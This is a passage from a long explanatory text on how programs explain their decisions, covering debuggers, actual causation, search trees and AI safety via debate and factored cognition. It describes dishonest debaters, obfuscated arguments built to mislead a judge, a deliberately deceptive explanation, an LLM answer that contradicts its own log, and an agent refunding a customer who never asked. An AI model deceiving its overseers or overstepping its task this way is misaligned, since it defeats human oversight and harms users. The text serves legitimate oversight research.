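The ArgoUML results are more convincing. Both groups had the same conditions and interface, except that one used the Whyline and the other used a debugger that pauses the program at a chosen line. All 20 people were master's students in software engineering who had never seen the code, and they had 30 minutes for each bug. Some people in the comparison group read the faulty procedure, decided it was unimportant and never went back to it. However, neither group could edit the program, and editing is a common way to investigate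 a bug, so the difference might be smaller in ordinary work.

These results mostly support "why did" questions. In Ko and Myers's earlier studies of Alice programmers, 68% of the questions people asked were about something that hadn't happened. But in the ArgoUML study, hardly anyone chose a "why didn't" question, and nobody chose more than two for either bug. The answers could take up to a minute to appear, which frustrated some people. Ko and Myers couldn't tell whether the participants had avoided these questions, overlooked them or not needed them.

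ArgoUML's list omitted any class (a unit of Java code) that shared its name with a class in another part of the project. People who found the code responsible still took considerable time to understand why it left those classes out. The Whyline could help them find the faulty procedure but had no information about what the procedure was meant to do.

### Two rules that lead to the same action

The black text box is one example of a more general problem. Suppose a bank's program checks every card payment against two rules, in this order:

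- *Amount rule:* block the payment if it is over £5,000.
- *Theft rule:* block the payment if someone has reported the card stolen.

The program stops as soon as one rule applies. Suppose a customer tries to pay £6,000 with a card that she reported stolen last week and has since found. The trace shows that the amount rule blocked the payment, but it contains nothing about the theft rule, because the program never checked it. MYCIN similarly skipped rule 178 once it had established the rule's conclusion with certainty. A dynamic slice also omits the theft rule, although a slice of the program's text would include it. If the bank tells the customer only that the payment was too large, she may try again with £4,000, and the theft rule will block that payment.

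The program would have blocked a smaller payment because of the theft report, and it would have blocked the £6,000 payment even if nobody had reported the card stolen. So if we test whether a fact caused the block by asking what would have happened without it, we wrongly conclude that neither the amount nor the theft report did.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, two computer scientists, developed a definition of actual cause that handles such cases. In the version that Halpern published in 2015, a fact is an actual cause of a result if it meets three conditions:

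1. The fact was true and the result happened.
2. Changing the fact would have changed the result, if one may also hold some other parts of the system as they actually were.
3. The fact contains nothing unnecessary, so no part of it would meet the second condition alone.

In the payment example, if we reduce the amount to £4,000 but hold fixed that the theft rule blocked nothing, as in the real run, the payment goes through. The amount was therefore an actual cause. If we remove the theft report instead, the amount rule still blocks the payment, whatever else we hold as it was, so the report was not a cause. The definition's result matches the trace, in which the amount rule blocked the payment.

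The answer changes if the program always checks both rules and blocks the payment when either applies. The theft rule then applied in the real run, so holding it fixed keeps the payment blocked even if the amount is smaller. The payment goes through only if both facts change. In Halpern's 2015 version, the two facts together are the cause and each is part of it, whereas Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions counted each fact as a cause by itself. The two programs block exactly the same payments, so you need the code or a trace to tell these cases apart.

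The definition's answer also depends on how someone describes the system. If the description includes only the amount, the theft report and the final decision, the definition gives the same answer for both programs, because the description leaves out whether the theft rule took effect. The code makes the choice of description less arbitrary than it would be for a historical event, but someone still has to decide how much detail to include.

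The customer may need to know more than the actual cause. It would help her more to hear both that the amount rule blocked this payment and that the theft report would have blocked it anyway. The bank's program could tell her this if it kept checking its rules after one applied. That would take very little extra computation with two rules, but it could be much harder with thousands of rules, or with rules that depend on one another.

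### Tests that the answer did not need

A trace can also contain steps that ran and influenced what the program did next, but that the answer didn't need. This can happen even in a decision tree, where the path for one case is short enough to read. Consider a lender that uses this tree:

- Is the loan over £10,000?
  - If yes, does the applicant have a guarantor?
    - If no, refuse.
    - If yes, does the applicant's income cover the repayments? Approve if it does and refuse if it doesn't.
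  - If no, does the applicant's income cover the repayments? Approve if it does and refuse if it doesn't.

A man with a guarantor and enough income asks for £15,000, and the lender approves the loan. His path has three tests. Using the whole path as an explanation implies that the lender approved the loan partly because it was over £10,000, which is absurd. One can find out which tests the answer needed by dropping each in turn and checking whether the result could change.

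| Test dropped | What could then happen | Does the answer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loan | A smaller loan would go straight to the income test, which he passes | No |
| Guarantor | The lender would refuse a large loan without one | Yes |
| Income | The lender would refuse him if his income were too low | Yes |

Only two of the three tests are needed to explain the approval, because this tree approves anyone with a guarantor and enough income, whatever the size of the loan. A dynamic slice would keep all three, because the size of the loan determined which question came next. The size does explain why the lender asked about a guarantor.

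In 2020, Yacine Izza, Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva proved that a decision tree's path can be longer than the explanation it contains by any amount, and gave a fast method for removing the unnecessary tests. They also found that most of the trees they examined, which standard software had learned from public data sets, had paths with tests that the answer didn't need. A decision tree's path contains everything that produced the answer, but someone who gives the whole path as the reason may be including tests that made no difference.

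### Questioning an agent that has beliefs and goals

Someone reading a Java trace has to work out what each step was for. Some agents are easier to question because they are written in languages based on beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a statement that the agent stores as true, such as "the robot is at position (5, 5)". A goal is a state that the agent is meant to bring about. A plan lists the steps to take when a particular event occurs, if a stated condition holds.

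In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues present a prototype that answers questions about agents written in one such language, Gwendolen. It searches back through the trace for the event relevant to the kind of question asked.

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Why did you perform this action? | The agent had selected a plan that included it |
| Why did you select that plan? | An event called for it, and its condition held |
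| Why did you believe this? | The agent perceived it, a plan added it, or it was there from the start |
| Why did you have this goal? | A plan added it, or it was there from the start |

In one example, a user asks why a robot lifted some rubble. The answer mentions the robot's belief that it was at (5, 5), and the user can click on that belief to ask where it came from. The user can keep asking until they reach something the robot perceived or the programmer supplied. This is similar to a doctor typing WHY and HOW to MYCIN, but here the user is asking about actions and not just about the program's questions.

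An agent may switch between several goals, so the event just before an action in the trace may be unrelated to it. The prototype numbers each strand of activity and searches for the most recent suitable event with the same number as the action. It also deliberately leaves out some facts. An earlier system by Michael Winikoff, intended for programmers, could explain a step partly by the success of the previous steps in its plan. Koeman and colleagues omitted this because they thought most users would not see it as part of the explanation.

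The researchers also replaced the program's internal terms with ordinary phrases, using a small dictionary that someone has to write for each application. They tried this with a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The developers read some of the explanations and thought they would be useful to the aircraft's operators, but the researchers had not yet tested them with any. They left "why not" questions for later work.

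The prototype's current explanations would not fully answer those questions. When several plans suit the same event, Gwendolen normally selects whichever comes first in the program. The prototype gives the event and the chosen plan's condition, but another plan for the same event may also have had a condition that held. The explanation is then true of both plans and doesn't tell the user why the agent chose one over the other. The trace does record all the plans that were available, so a later version could compare them and, for some choices, explain that the programmer had written one plan above the other.

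## Summarising a search for someone who asks about one move

An explanation of a Gwendolen agent can be short because a programmer wrote the agent's plans in advance. A chess program has no such plans, and the proof behind one of its moves can run to billions of positions. Anyone who explains the move has to pick out a few lines of play based on what the reader asked.

### Three summaries of one search

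The small tree from the discussion of pruning is enough to compare the usual ways to summarise a search. Black's replies lead to scores of 3 or 5 after White's move A, 2 or 9 after B, and 6 or 1 after C. The program plays A and never examines the 9.

| Summary | What the reader sees | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal variation | A, then Black's first reply: 3 | What does the program expect to happen? | Every other move |
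| Principal variation and a refutation of B | The same line, plus B, then Black's first reply: 2 | Why A rather than B? | C, and Black's other reply to A |
| Table of scores | A 3, B 2, C 1 | How close was the choice? | Every reply, and the fact that B's 2 is only an upper limit |

The principal variation suits a reader who wants to know what will probably happen next, and they can compare it with the game as it unfolds. It doesn't help someone who expected B, because B isn't in it.

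For someone who asks about move B, the shortest good answer adds a refutation, which is a reply showing that B is no better than a move already found. Black's first reply holds B to 2, and White can get 3 by playing A. This isn't a proof, because A's value also depends on the 5, which the summary omits. In a real game the summary omits more, because it shows only one continuation for White after Black's reply. The reader may see another that seems to rescue B, and the program then has to show why that one fails too. A good player will probably need only a line or two, since they can see that a position without a queen is lost.

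A program sometimes rejects a move without finding a refutation, because it rates another move slightly higher. Deep Blue preferred 26.f4 to Bd1 by 0.03 of a pawn, so the line it expected after Bd1 ended in a position that it rated almost as highly. Someone given only that line as the reason for rejecting Bd1 would think Bd1 was a mistake, so the summary needs to show the margin next to the line.

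A table of scores gives the margins, but readers can easily read too much into it. Because of pruning, B's score in the table above means "2 or less", so the search gives no evidence that B is better than C, even though the table appears to rank B second. Many chess programs can calculate exact scores for several moves on request, but this takes longer because they can't drop B so early.

### Searching by sampling

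With alpha-beta pruning, a program at least has a refutation on record for every move it rejects. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, doesn't guarantee even that. It samples possible futures and spends most of its time on the promising ones. Qian, Miller and Zhao (2025), in *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining*, describe four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

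1. It follows moves down the tree it has built so far, favouring those with good results but sometimes trying neglected ones.
2. It adds a new position at the end of that path.
3. It plays the game on from there, often with random moves, and notes the result.
4. It goes back up the path, adding one visit to each position and updating its average result.

The program then plays the move with the best record, which can mean the highest average or the most visits.

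Suppose it searched the small tree this way. At first it would pick Black's replies more or less at random, and B would look best, because 2 and 9 average 5.5, against 4 for A and 3.5 for C. As results came in, it would try Black's stronger replies more often, and B's average would fall towards 2. After 20 visits to B, 17 to the reply worth 2 and three to the reply worth 9, the average would be 3.05. No line of play leads to that value, which depends partly on how often the program tried a reply that no sensible opponent would choose.

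Visit counts explain a choice even less well. The program visits a move often because its results have been good, so "A had more visits than B" can accurately describe how the program chose without explaining what is wrong with B. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, a version of the game with nine small boards. The program gave its chosen move a 54.04% chance of winning, and one alternative a chance 0.02% higher. The explanation it generated for rejecting the alternative was that it had fewer visits. A player can reasonably conclude that the two moves were about equal, but can't tell what either was meant to achieve.

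### The case for "explainable search"

Baier and Kaisers proposed explainable search as its own research field because they thought existing explanation methods worked at the wrong scale. Some methods describe a program's whole strategy, which for a student with a chess tutor would be a lecture on how the tutor plays. Others explain one decision in isolation, for example by highlighting the upper left corner of the board as the part that most affected the move. The student wants an explanation between these two, covering what could happen next, which outcomes the program looked at, and how it compared them. A search tree already contains this information, unlike a neural network that picks a move directly.

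They also argue that one answer will rarely be enough. A student who hears that a bishop move puts pressure on a rook may ask whether the knight could do the same, and three moves later may ask why the plan has changed. So the program has to keep answering as the game goes on, and it should keep a record of what it has already explained.

The most difficult problem Baier and Kaisers discuss concerns moves that the search avoided. Suppose the tutor recommends a quiet move and the student asks why White doesn't take the queen instead. The search is guided by what the program learned from earlier games, and it may never have explored the capture because it leads to an obviously bad exchange. The best reason for the quiet move is then missing from the search tree. Baier and Kaisers suggest running a new search that concentrates on the capture, which may show the student what goes wrong or show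 that the student was right. Even if the student was right, they warn, the first search may have been a sensible use of limited time.

The new search can justify the quiet move, but it played no part in choosing it. The program skipped the capture because its learned guidance rated the capture poorly, and it hadn't yet searched the line it later shows the student. A faithful explanation would separate the lines the program searched before it moved from those it searched afterwards.

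### Questions in logic, answers in templates

Baier later worked on a system that answers such questions for a bus service. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) starts with a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search to assign each passenger's request to a vehicle. A dispatcher may want to know why the planner didn't send a closer vehicle.

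Computation tree logic is a notation for statements about branching futures. AG before a condition means that it holds at every point in every future, and EF means that it holds at some point in at least one. The dispatcher fills in a sentence such as "Why wasn't [passenger] assigned to [another vehicle]?" and the system translates it into conditions in this notation. It first checks whether the other vehicle would ever exceed its capacity. If not, it checks whether the vehicle would pick the passenger up and drop them off on time. If the search has barely explored that vehicle, the dispatcher can ask for more information, which makes the system search further.

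The answer is also a template sentence, filled in with figures from the search tree. In one example, about a late drop-off, the planner has simulated roughly 150 futures. The passenger arrives late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes, mainly because the vehicle has about four other stops to make first. A dispatcher can use this answer, but the figures cover only the futures the planner sampled, and it sampled the promising ones most. The planner chose by comparing totals that combined completed trips with punctuality, rather than testing each condition separately, so a vehicle that would sometimes be late may have been rejected for some other reason.

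Fixed sentences limit what people can ask, so *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model that translates free-form questions into logic. Someone still has to decide which conditions matter for buses, and do so again for each new application.

Kowalski and colleagues wanted explanations that need no such knowledge, for use in Ludii, a system that can play more than 1,400 games, including ancient and newly invented ones. They used data that common improvements to Monte Carlo tree search already collect. One improvement records the best and worst results still possible from each position. When the two are the same, the program has proved the result.

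In their example from Breakthrough, a game in which players race pieces across a board, the chosen move had an average score of 0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an alternative had 0.39. The program had also proved that the chosen move wins in two turns. From the scores alone, a reader would think the move only slightly better, but the explanation includes the proven win, which a player can check like a forced checkmate in chess.

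Without a proof, the same method can mislead. In Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.91% chance of winning. The explanation lists 95 other moves with higher estimates, one of them 100%, and classes 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins. According to the explanation, the program chose its move because of another statistic, which also counts games in which a player made the same move later. The moves with near-perfect estimates probably had tiny samples, since a single winning simulation is enough to give a move a 100% estimate, but a reader would conclude that the program had passed over dozens of near-certain wins. The program ran 4,671 simulations, 1,111 of them on the chosen move. Printing the number of simulations beside each percentage would prevent this misreading. Kowalski and colleagues present these examples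 as a proof of concept and report no test with players.

### A fluent answer that departs from its log

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tried to do without logic and templates by giving the search record to a language model. Their system works in five stages:

1. It saves the search tree, including visit counts and estimated values.
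2. A language model works out what type of question the user has asked, and which position, action or path it concerns.
3. A set of rules, with a person's help, determines whether the saved tree contains enough to answer it.
4. If it doesn't, the planner searches further from the position in question.
5. The language model writes an answer from the statistics.

They tested it on FrozenLake, a grid world in which an agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The agent sometimes slides in a direction it didn't choose. The researchers wrote 21 questions and marked the results by hand.

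| What they checked | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 (85.7%) |
| Position | 20 of 21 (95.2%) |
| Action | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |
| Path | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Whether the saved tree was sufficient | 21 of 21 (100%) |
| Answer passed all content checks | 15 of 21 (71.4%) |

The errors about actions matter most. If someone asks why the agent didn't go up and the system looks up a different action, it answers a question that nobody asked. The perfect score belongs to the rules, not to the language model. The content checks were also lenient, because they tested whether an answer mentioned the right actions and some evidence about risk, not whether what it said about them was true. (The paper's text and its table also disagree slightly on the results of the separate checks.)

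Lu and colleagues print one answer in full. The user has asked why the agent chose Left, and the answer gives these figures for the agent's options:

| Action | Average value | Risk, where the answer explains the rejection | Risk, where it lists the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.733 | | 58.4% |
| Down | −0.789 | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | −0.761 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Up | Missing | Missing | Missing |

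The answer's first claim, that Left had the highest average value of all possible actions, is a good start, but the reader can't check it because Up is missing. The answer then gives Down's high risk, 34.1%, as the reason the agent rejected it, but a few lines later it lists the risk of the same action as 78.4%. If both figures are meant to measure the same thing, at least one doesn't match the log. If 34.1% is correct, Down was the safest of the three and the stated reason for rejecting it is backwards. It also isn't clear that the planner compared risks at all, since a fall presumably lowers an action's average value and risk may have counted only in that way.

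The prose is confident and well organised, and someone reading quickly would probably miss these problems. Lu and colleagues point out the missing action and the answer's length, but not the conflicting figures. A short program could have caught the missing action and the conflicting figures by checking that every available action appears and comparing each number with the log entry for that action. A safer design would copy the numbers straight from the log, as templates already do, and have the language model write only the words around them.

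### What people make of a displayed tree

One alternative to summarising the search tree is to show it to people. An and colleagues compared the two. They gave 82 people five bus-planning problems, each with a map, a picture of the search tree and the text from their logic-based system. People rated the text highest for how well they understood it, how satisfying and complete it was, and how much it helped them judge the planner's reliability. They rated the tree below the map on understanding and satisfaction, although about 60% of them knew at least the basics of Monte Carlo tree search. Their understanding of the tree didn't seem to improve much by the fifth problem. These are people's own ratings, so they don't show whether the text would have helped anyone spot a bad assignment.

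Researchers at Oregon State University looked more closely at how people use a tree. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, asked 11 students to assess a program playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two sides buy units each round to attack each other's bases. The students saw the four purchases the program rated best, the opponent's four best replies, and the predicted result, with the principal variation in green. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, added a second study with 22 students. One group could explore such a tree on screen, while the other saw only the program's options and a value for each, in effect a table of scores.

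Students with the tree made 48 comments that drew on what they had seen, compared with 20 from students with only the scores. Those with the tree compared its predictions with the next round and noticed errors, such as a wrong forecast of the enemy's marines. Those with only the scores mostly objected to the program's strategy. The numbers are small and depend on how the researchers classified written answers, but they suggest that a line of play gives people something to check that a score doesn't.

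The tree also caused problems. Some students in the first study were sure that the program had a long-term plan to destroy a particular base, although it looked only two rounds ahead. In the second study, 10 of the 21 students whose screen recordings survived only panned and zoomed. They never opened another branch, so the only explanation they saw was what the designers had chosen to display first.

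Several students asked why the program hadn't spent all its money. This question compares the program's choice with every purchase that would have used all the money, so showing that one of these was worse wouldn't answer it. The program would have to find the best of these purchases and compare it with its own choice. One of these students also asked, "Where does the % come from?" The percentages at the ends of the tree came from a neural network, and the tree contained nothing about how the network had produced them.

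A study of the puzzle SameGame suggests that people find descriptions of the board more useful than bare statistics when a program explains a move. Players remove groups of blocks of the same colour, and larger groups score more. In *Explainable Search: An Exploratory Study in SameGame*, Sironi, Wilbik and Winands (2023) showed 22 people, most of them experts in AI but new to the puzzle, several explanations of moves that a Monte Carlo tree search had recommended. Some explanations gave statistics, such as that a move had the highest maximum score and that the program had evaluated it 3,307,849 times. Others described the board, such as that the move would leave larger groups of one colour. On a five-point scale of usefulness, the statistics averaged 2.47, the descriptions 3.79 and combinations 3.50. Each type of explanation came with a different board, which may account for some of the difference.

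The participants thus preferred explanations that were further from how the program chose its moves. It chose them by their scores. The features of the board are closer to a justification, although the program's simulated games did favour building large groups. The researchers also wrote a deliberately deceptive explanation, which gave bad features as reasons for the recommended move and good features as reasons against another. Participants rated its usefulness at 3.45 on average, well above the accurate statistics. The researchers suspect that its length made it look thorough and distracted people from checking it against the board. This is a reason for caution about any study that measures explanations only by how people rate them, including the one with the bus service.

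### Chess commentary checked against an engine

John Nunn's remark that 26.f4 opened a second front is the kind of explanation most chess players want, and language models can now produce such remarks easily. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) discusses commentary that reads well but doesn't fit the position. It also warns against using a second language model to grade the first, because both are likely to have the same weaknesses at chess. Researchers have therefore turned to chess engines, which analyse positions by searching.

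Lee, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines*, gave a language model an assessment of each move and a suggested alternative. With that help, it wrote of one move, "Still not the best move here (5.O-O is best), but ok." Without it, the model wrote only about finishing "this little fight". The first comment is much better, but it only ranks the moves and doesn't explain why one is better. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), the language model receives more of the search, in the form of a small tree with the best moves and the opponent's possible replies. It has to describe the tree briefly and well enough for another player to follow. This suggests testing a summary by checking whether someone who reads it can then find the moves.

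Engines can also check commentary after someone has written it. *Hallucinations on the Board* proposes splitting a comment into single claims, testing the factual ones with chess software, and comparing the rest of its coverage with points that experts made. Human comments need checking too. For *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026), researchers collected about 25,000 annotated examples from books and websites and kept 10,000 after removing poor ones, including any that contradicted an engine, such as comments praising a blunder.

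An engine can confirm that a move loses a pawn, but not that a player chose or avoided the move for that reason. *GameCommBench* (2026), a set of tests for game commentary, puts "How good is this move?" and "Why was it played?" under the same heading. An engine's analysis directly addresses the first question, but it answers the second only if it comes from the search the program used to choose that move.

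The engine's numbers are also a poor guide to which moves deserve a comment. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) reports that one version of its commentary system wrote too much about evaluation shifts of 0.1 to 0.3, which human commentators ignore. It also missed sacrifices and quiet winning moves that hardly changed the evaluation. Such a system might well have failed to comment on 26.f4, because Deep Blue's score for the move hardly changed during its last few searches.

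## Opening up the reasoning one step at a time

The writer of a summary has to decide what to leave out before knowing what the reader will doubt. A program can instead give a short answer and let the reader ask for the reasons behind any step, then for the reasons behind those. MYCIN's users did this with the WHY and HOW commands. A chess program could first show its move and a score, then let the reader open that move, or any other, to see what follows.

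### Following one line

Suppose a program has searched 12 plies deep, with 35 moves in every position. The reader sees all 35 moves with their scores and picks one, then sees the 35 replies with their scores and picks one, and so on. By the end of the line, the reader has seen 35 × 12 = 420 scores.

| What the reader looks at | Items | Time at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| One line, without the alternatives | 12 | 12 seconds |
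| One line, with every option at each step | 420 | 7 minutes |
| The smallest complete proof | 3.7 billion | 116 years |

Going back to open a different first move requires up to 385 more scores. Following one line after each of the other 34 first moves would add 13,090 scores and take a little over three and a half hours.

It takes so little work because the reader takes most of the scores on trust. They open 12 of the 420 moves and accept the other 408 scores, although each of those, except at the last ply, summarizes a further search. The reader can use the minimax rule to check that the scores are consistent. But if the program scores one end position wrongly and carries the error up the tree correctly, the scores will still be consistent. White's strategy in this search has about 1.8 billion end positions. If one wrong score among them is enough to ruin the chosen move, a reader who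 picks Black's replies at random has about one chance in 1.8 billion of finding it.

Strong players do much better than that because they know which replies look dangerous. A weaker player may open the wrong steps. Baier and Kaisers expect that a grandmaster will sometimes be right when the program is wrong, so they want the reader's objections to be able to change the search.

In November 2023, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong posted *AI debate*, an exercise in which readers could question two chess advisers, C and D. The contributor wrote the answers for both, and at least one adviser was deceptive. C recommended the pawn move h3, which a chess engine rated as two pawns in White's favour, and D recommended h4, which the engine rated as two pawns in Black's favour. One reader, with an estimated Chess.com rating of 1450, questioned both advisers about several lines and then chose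 D with 75% confidence. A pawn capture refutes h4, but the reader never asked C about it because D had already given a line in which White came out ahead after that capture. Even after learning the answer and following the line for 12 plies, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning. The advisers were allowed only to answer readers' questions, not to respond to each other, so C couldn't point out the problem unless a reader asked.

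### Splitting a question into small parts

If the reader can't tell which step to open, one solution is to have somebody check every step. Factored cognition splits a large question into parts that people or programs can answer without seeing the whole, then combines their answers. A minimax search in chess splits perfectly, because one worker can report the highest of 35 move scores and another the lowest of 35 reply scores without knowing any chess.

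The smallest proof for a 12-ply search would need billions of small checks, so researchers want to train machines to do most of the work. Beth Barnes, who has worked on this approach and on debate, described one method in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. A model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then tackles a larger task by passing parts of it to the model, and a second model learns to imitate the two of them working together. Each further round produces a model that stands in for a deeper tree of helpers.

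Some questions are hard to split into useful steps. Deep Blue scored 26.f4 higher than Bd1 by 0.03 of a pawn, and each score was a sum over thousands of possible patterns. Workers could check every addition without any of them finding a reason that a chess player would recognise.

Expert knowledge causes a similar difficulty. Barnes and Christiano argue in *Debate update* (2020) that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may rely on concepts that took years to learn, or on a feel for what usually works.

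An answer can also mislead even when all its parts are true. In the case of the agent that refunded a customer who had only asked for news of a late parcel, one worker confirms that the parcel was late, another that the company sometimes refunds late parcels, and a third that the customer wrote to complain about the delay. None of them would notice that the customer hadn't asked for a refund. Barnes and Christiano address this by also asking at every level whether the smaller answers support the larger one.

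### Letting an opponent choose the step

Debate avoids checking every part by having an opponent look for the weak one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly:

1. Two players see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most true and useful things.
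4. One player's win is the other's loss.

The small tree from earlier shows why this can be quick. Black's replies to White's move B lead to scores of 2 and 9. If Alice claims that B is worth 9, Bob only has to play the reply that leads to 2, and the judge only has to look at that one position. If Alice correctly claims that A is worth 3, Bob can't find a reply that leads to a lower score.

In an ordinary argument, the branches are points and counterpoints. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that a fast passport service takes only two weeks. They never list every advantage of both places. A player who abandons Alaska halfway through and suggests Hawaii loses, because switching concedes that Bali was better than Alaska.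 A player can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made several. Without these rules, the debate would branch and soon become as long as the tree it was meant to replace.

Irving and colleagues compare this to a game of Go. The best first move depends on the whole tree of possible games, but one game between two strong players is evidence about that move, because each player would have played better moves if they had found them. Even a novice can tell who won by counting the score at the end.

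The comparison works less well for the chess searches discussed here. A 12-ply line usually stops in the middle of a game, so the judge has to trust the evaluation function or the debaters have to play to the end. Both debaters may also miss the same thing. Two copies of Deep Blue debating 45.Ra6 would probably both have overlooked the queen move that might have saved Kasparov. Irving and colleagues allow a player to argue that a question is too deep to settle. In a game with a move limit, that player can prove it by surviving until the limit is reached.

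Debate also produces a justification for a decision, which may differ from how the program made it. Barnes and Christiano say that even an honest debater may have to present an argument unlike the reasoning that led to the answer, because that reasoning relied on shortcuts the judge wouldn't accept. A debate could therefore show that 26.f4 was a good move without showing why Deep Blue chose it.

### What debate can settle in principle

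Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to ask how hard a question a judge could answer with the debaters' help. In the table, a "reasonable" amount of time or memory is one that doesn't grow explosively as the question gets longer.

| Class | What a computer can do | Example | Help the judge needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Find the answer in a reasonable time | Is this number prime? | None |
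| NP | Check a proposed solution in a reasonable time | Does this large sudoku have a solution? | One adviser who can find it |
| PSPACE | Find the answer with reasonable memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win in Go within a set number of moves? | Two debaters |

For the Go question, a single adviser can't just show the judge a solution, because a winning plan needs an answer to every reply and may be far too long to read. The question has the form "is there a move for me such that, whatever you reply, there is a move for me, and so on?" A debate has the same form. Alice supplies her moves, Bob supplies the replies, and the judge checks the end of the one line they produce. Irving and colleagues used this shared form to show that debate can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that most experts believe is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

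Another of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes up to a million. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499, and Bob challenges her. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

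The result assumes that both debaters always find the best thing to say, however much computation that takes, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Bob can beat Alice only if he knows the right count for every range she names. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and say experiments are needed to find out whether debate works with real people and programs.

### An early test with six pixels

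The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs could see the whole image, but the judge, a neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. One program had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They named their digits, then took turns revealing pixels. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change digit | Debate, liar must commit to a digit |
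|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate columns give the share of images for which the honest program won. These percentages aren't quite comparable with those for the judge working alone, because the judge then had to choose among ten digits, but between only two in the last column. On the other hand, the liar counted as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled the judge.

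Making the liar commit to a digit in advance raised the honest program's share of wins by 25.5 percentage points with 4 pixels and 14.5 with 6. Without that rule, the liar could wait to see which pixels were revealed, then claim whichever wrong digit fitted them. The lies that still worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues blame this on the rule that the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one couldn't point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

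### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions and found that the dishonest side had many tricks. Some debaters made vague statements and later claimed to have meant whatever suited them. The researchers then let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater who had made the statement, without telling the copy which part of the argument was in dispute. The debater therefore has to commit in advance, like the liar in the image experiment.

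They had no such fix for a trick they called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a fatal flaw, but neither the debater nor the honest opponent knows where the flaw is.

In a tidied version of one of their examples, the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any factors besides 1 and itself. It does, and a standard test can show this without finding them. The dishonest debater denies it by picking a number X and making two claims:

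- RSA-2048 has no such factor below X.
- It has none from X up to its square root.

At least one claim must be false, because any number that has factors has one no larger than its square root. But an honest debater who could always identify the false claim could use this to find the factors, which nobody is known to have done. If the judge asks for more detail, the dishonest debater divides each range again.

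Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this type. They worry more about the physics questions, for which they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones. The dishonest debater repeatedly adds a related claim that has about an even chance of being true. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that they are all true is less than one in a thousand, and the debater can use the false ones to support almost anything.

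A judge who requires critics to identify the flawed step will let obfuscated arguments win. But if the judge accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere" as an objection, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a sound one.

The judge could check steps at random, but how well that works depends on how many flaws a false argument needs. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps. If only one is wrong, checking 100 of them finds it 10% of the time. If a false conclusion would require 100 wrong steps, checking 30 finds at least one about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on an argument only when random checking would work, because the argument is small enough or because it would fail only with many mistakes. They see the same limit for methods that split a question among helpers.

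This objection applies less to a recorded chess search, because a computer can recalculate the scores and find the wrong one. A debater with about as much computing power as the program that made the record can read every entry, even though the judge can't. The objection applies when finding the flaw takes more computation than either side can do.

### Replies to the objection

One reply tries to reduce the honest side's work in preparing its case, which in the 2018 version might take an astronomical number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side can always win with a reasonable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses astronomically more. The rules also cover systems that behave partly at random, which the earlier halving method for simulations did not. But they assume that somebody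 can break the task into steps a person could judge, and few enough for the honest side to carry out. A model that answers from something like an expert's intuition may have no such steps.

In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate to address obfuscated arguments. The prover splits a claim into parts. The estimator only gives the probability that each part is true, and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that part.

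For RSA-2048, the estimator could give each claim a probability of 50%. The dishonest prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it can't reliably pick which probability to attack. The judge no longer has to reward someone merely for saying there is a mistake somewhere.

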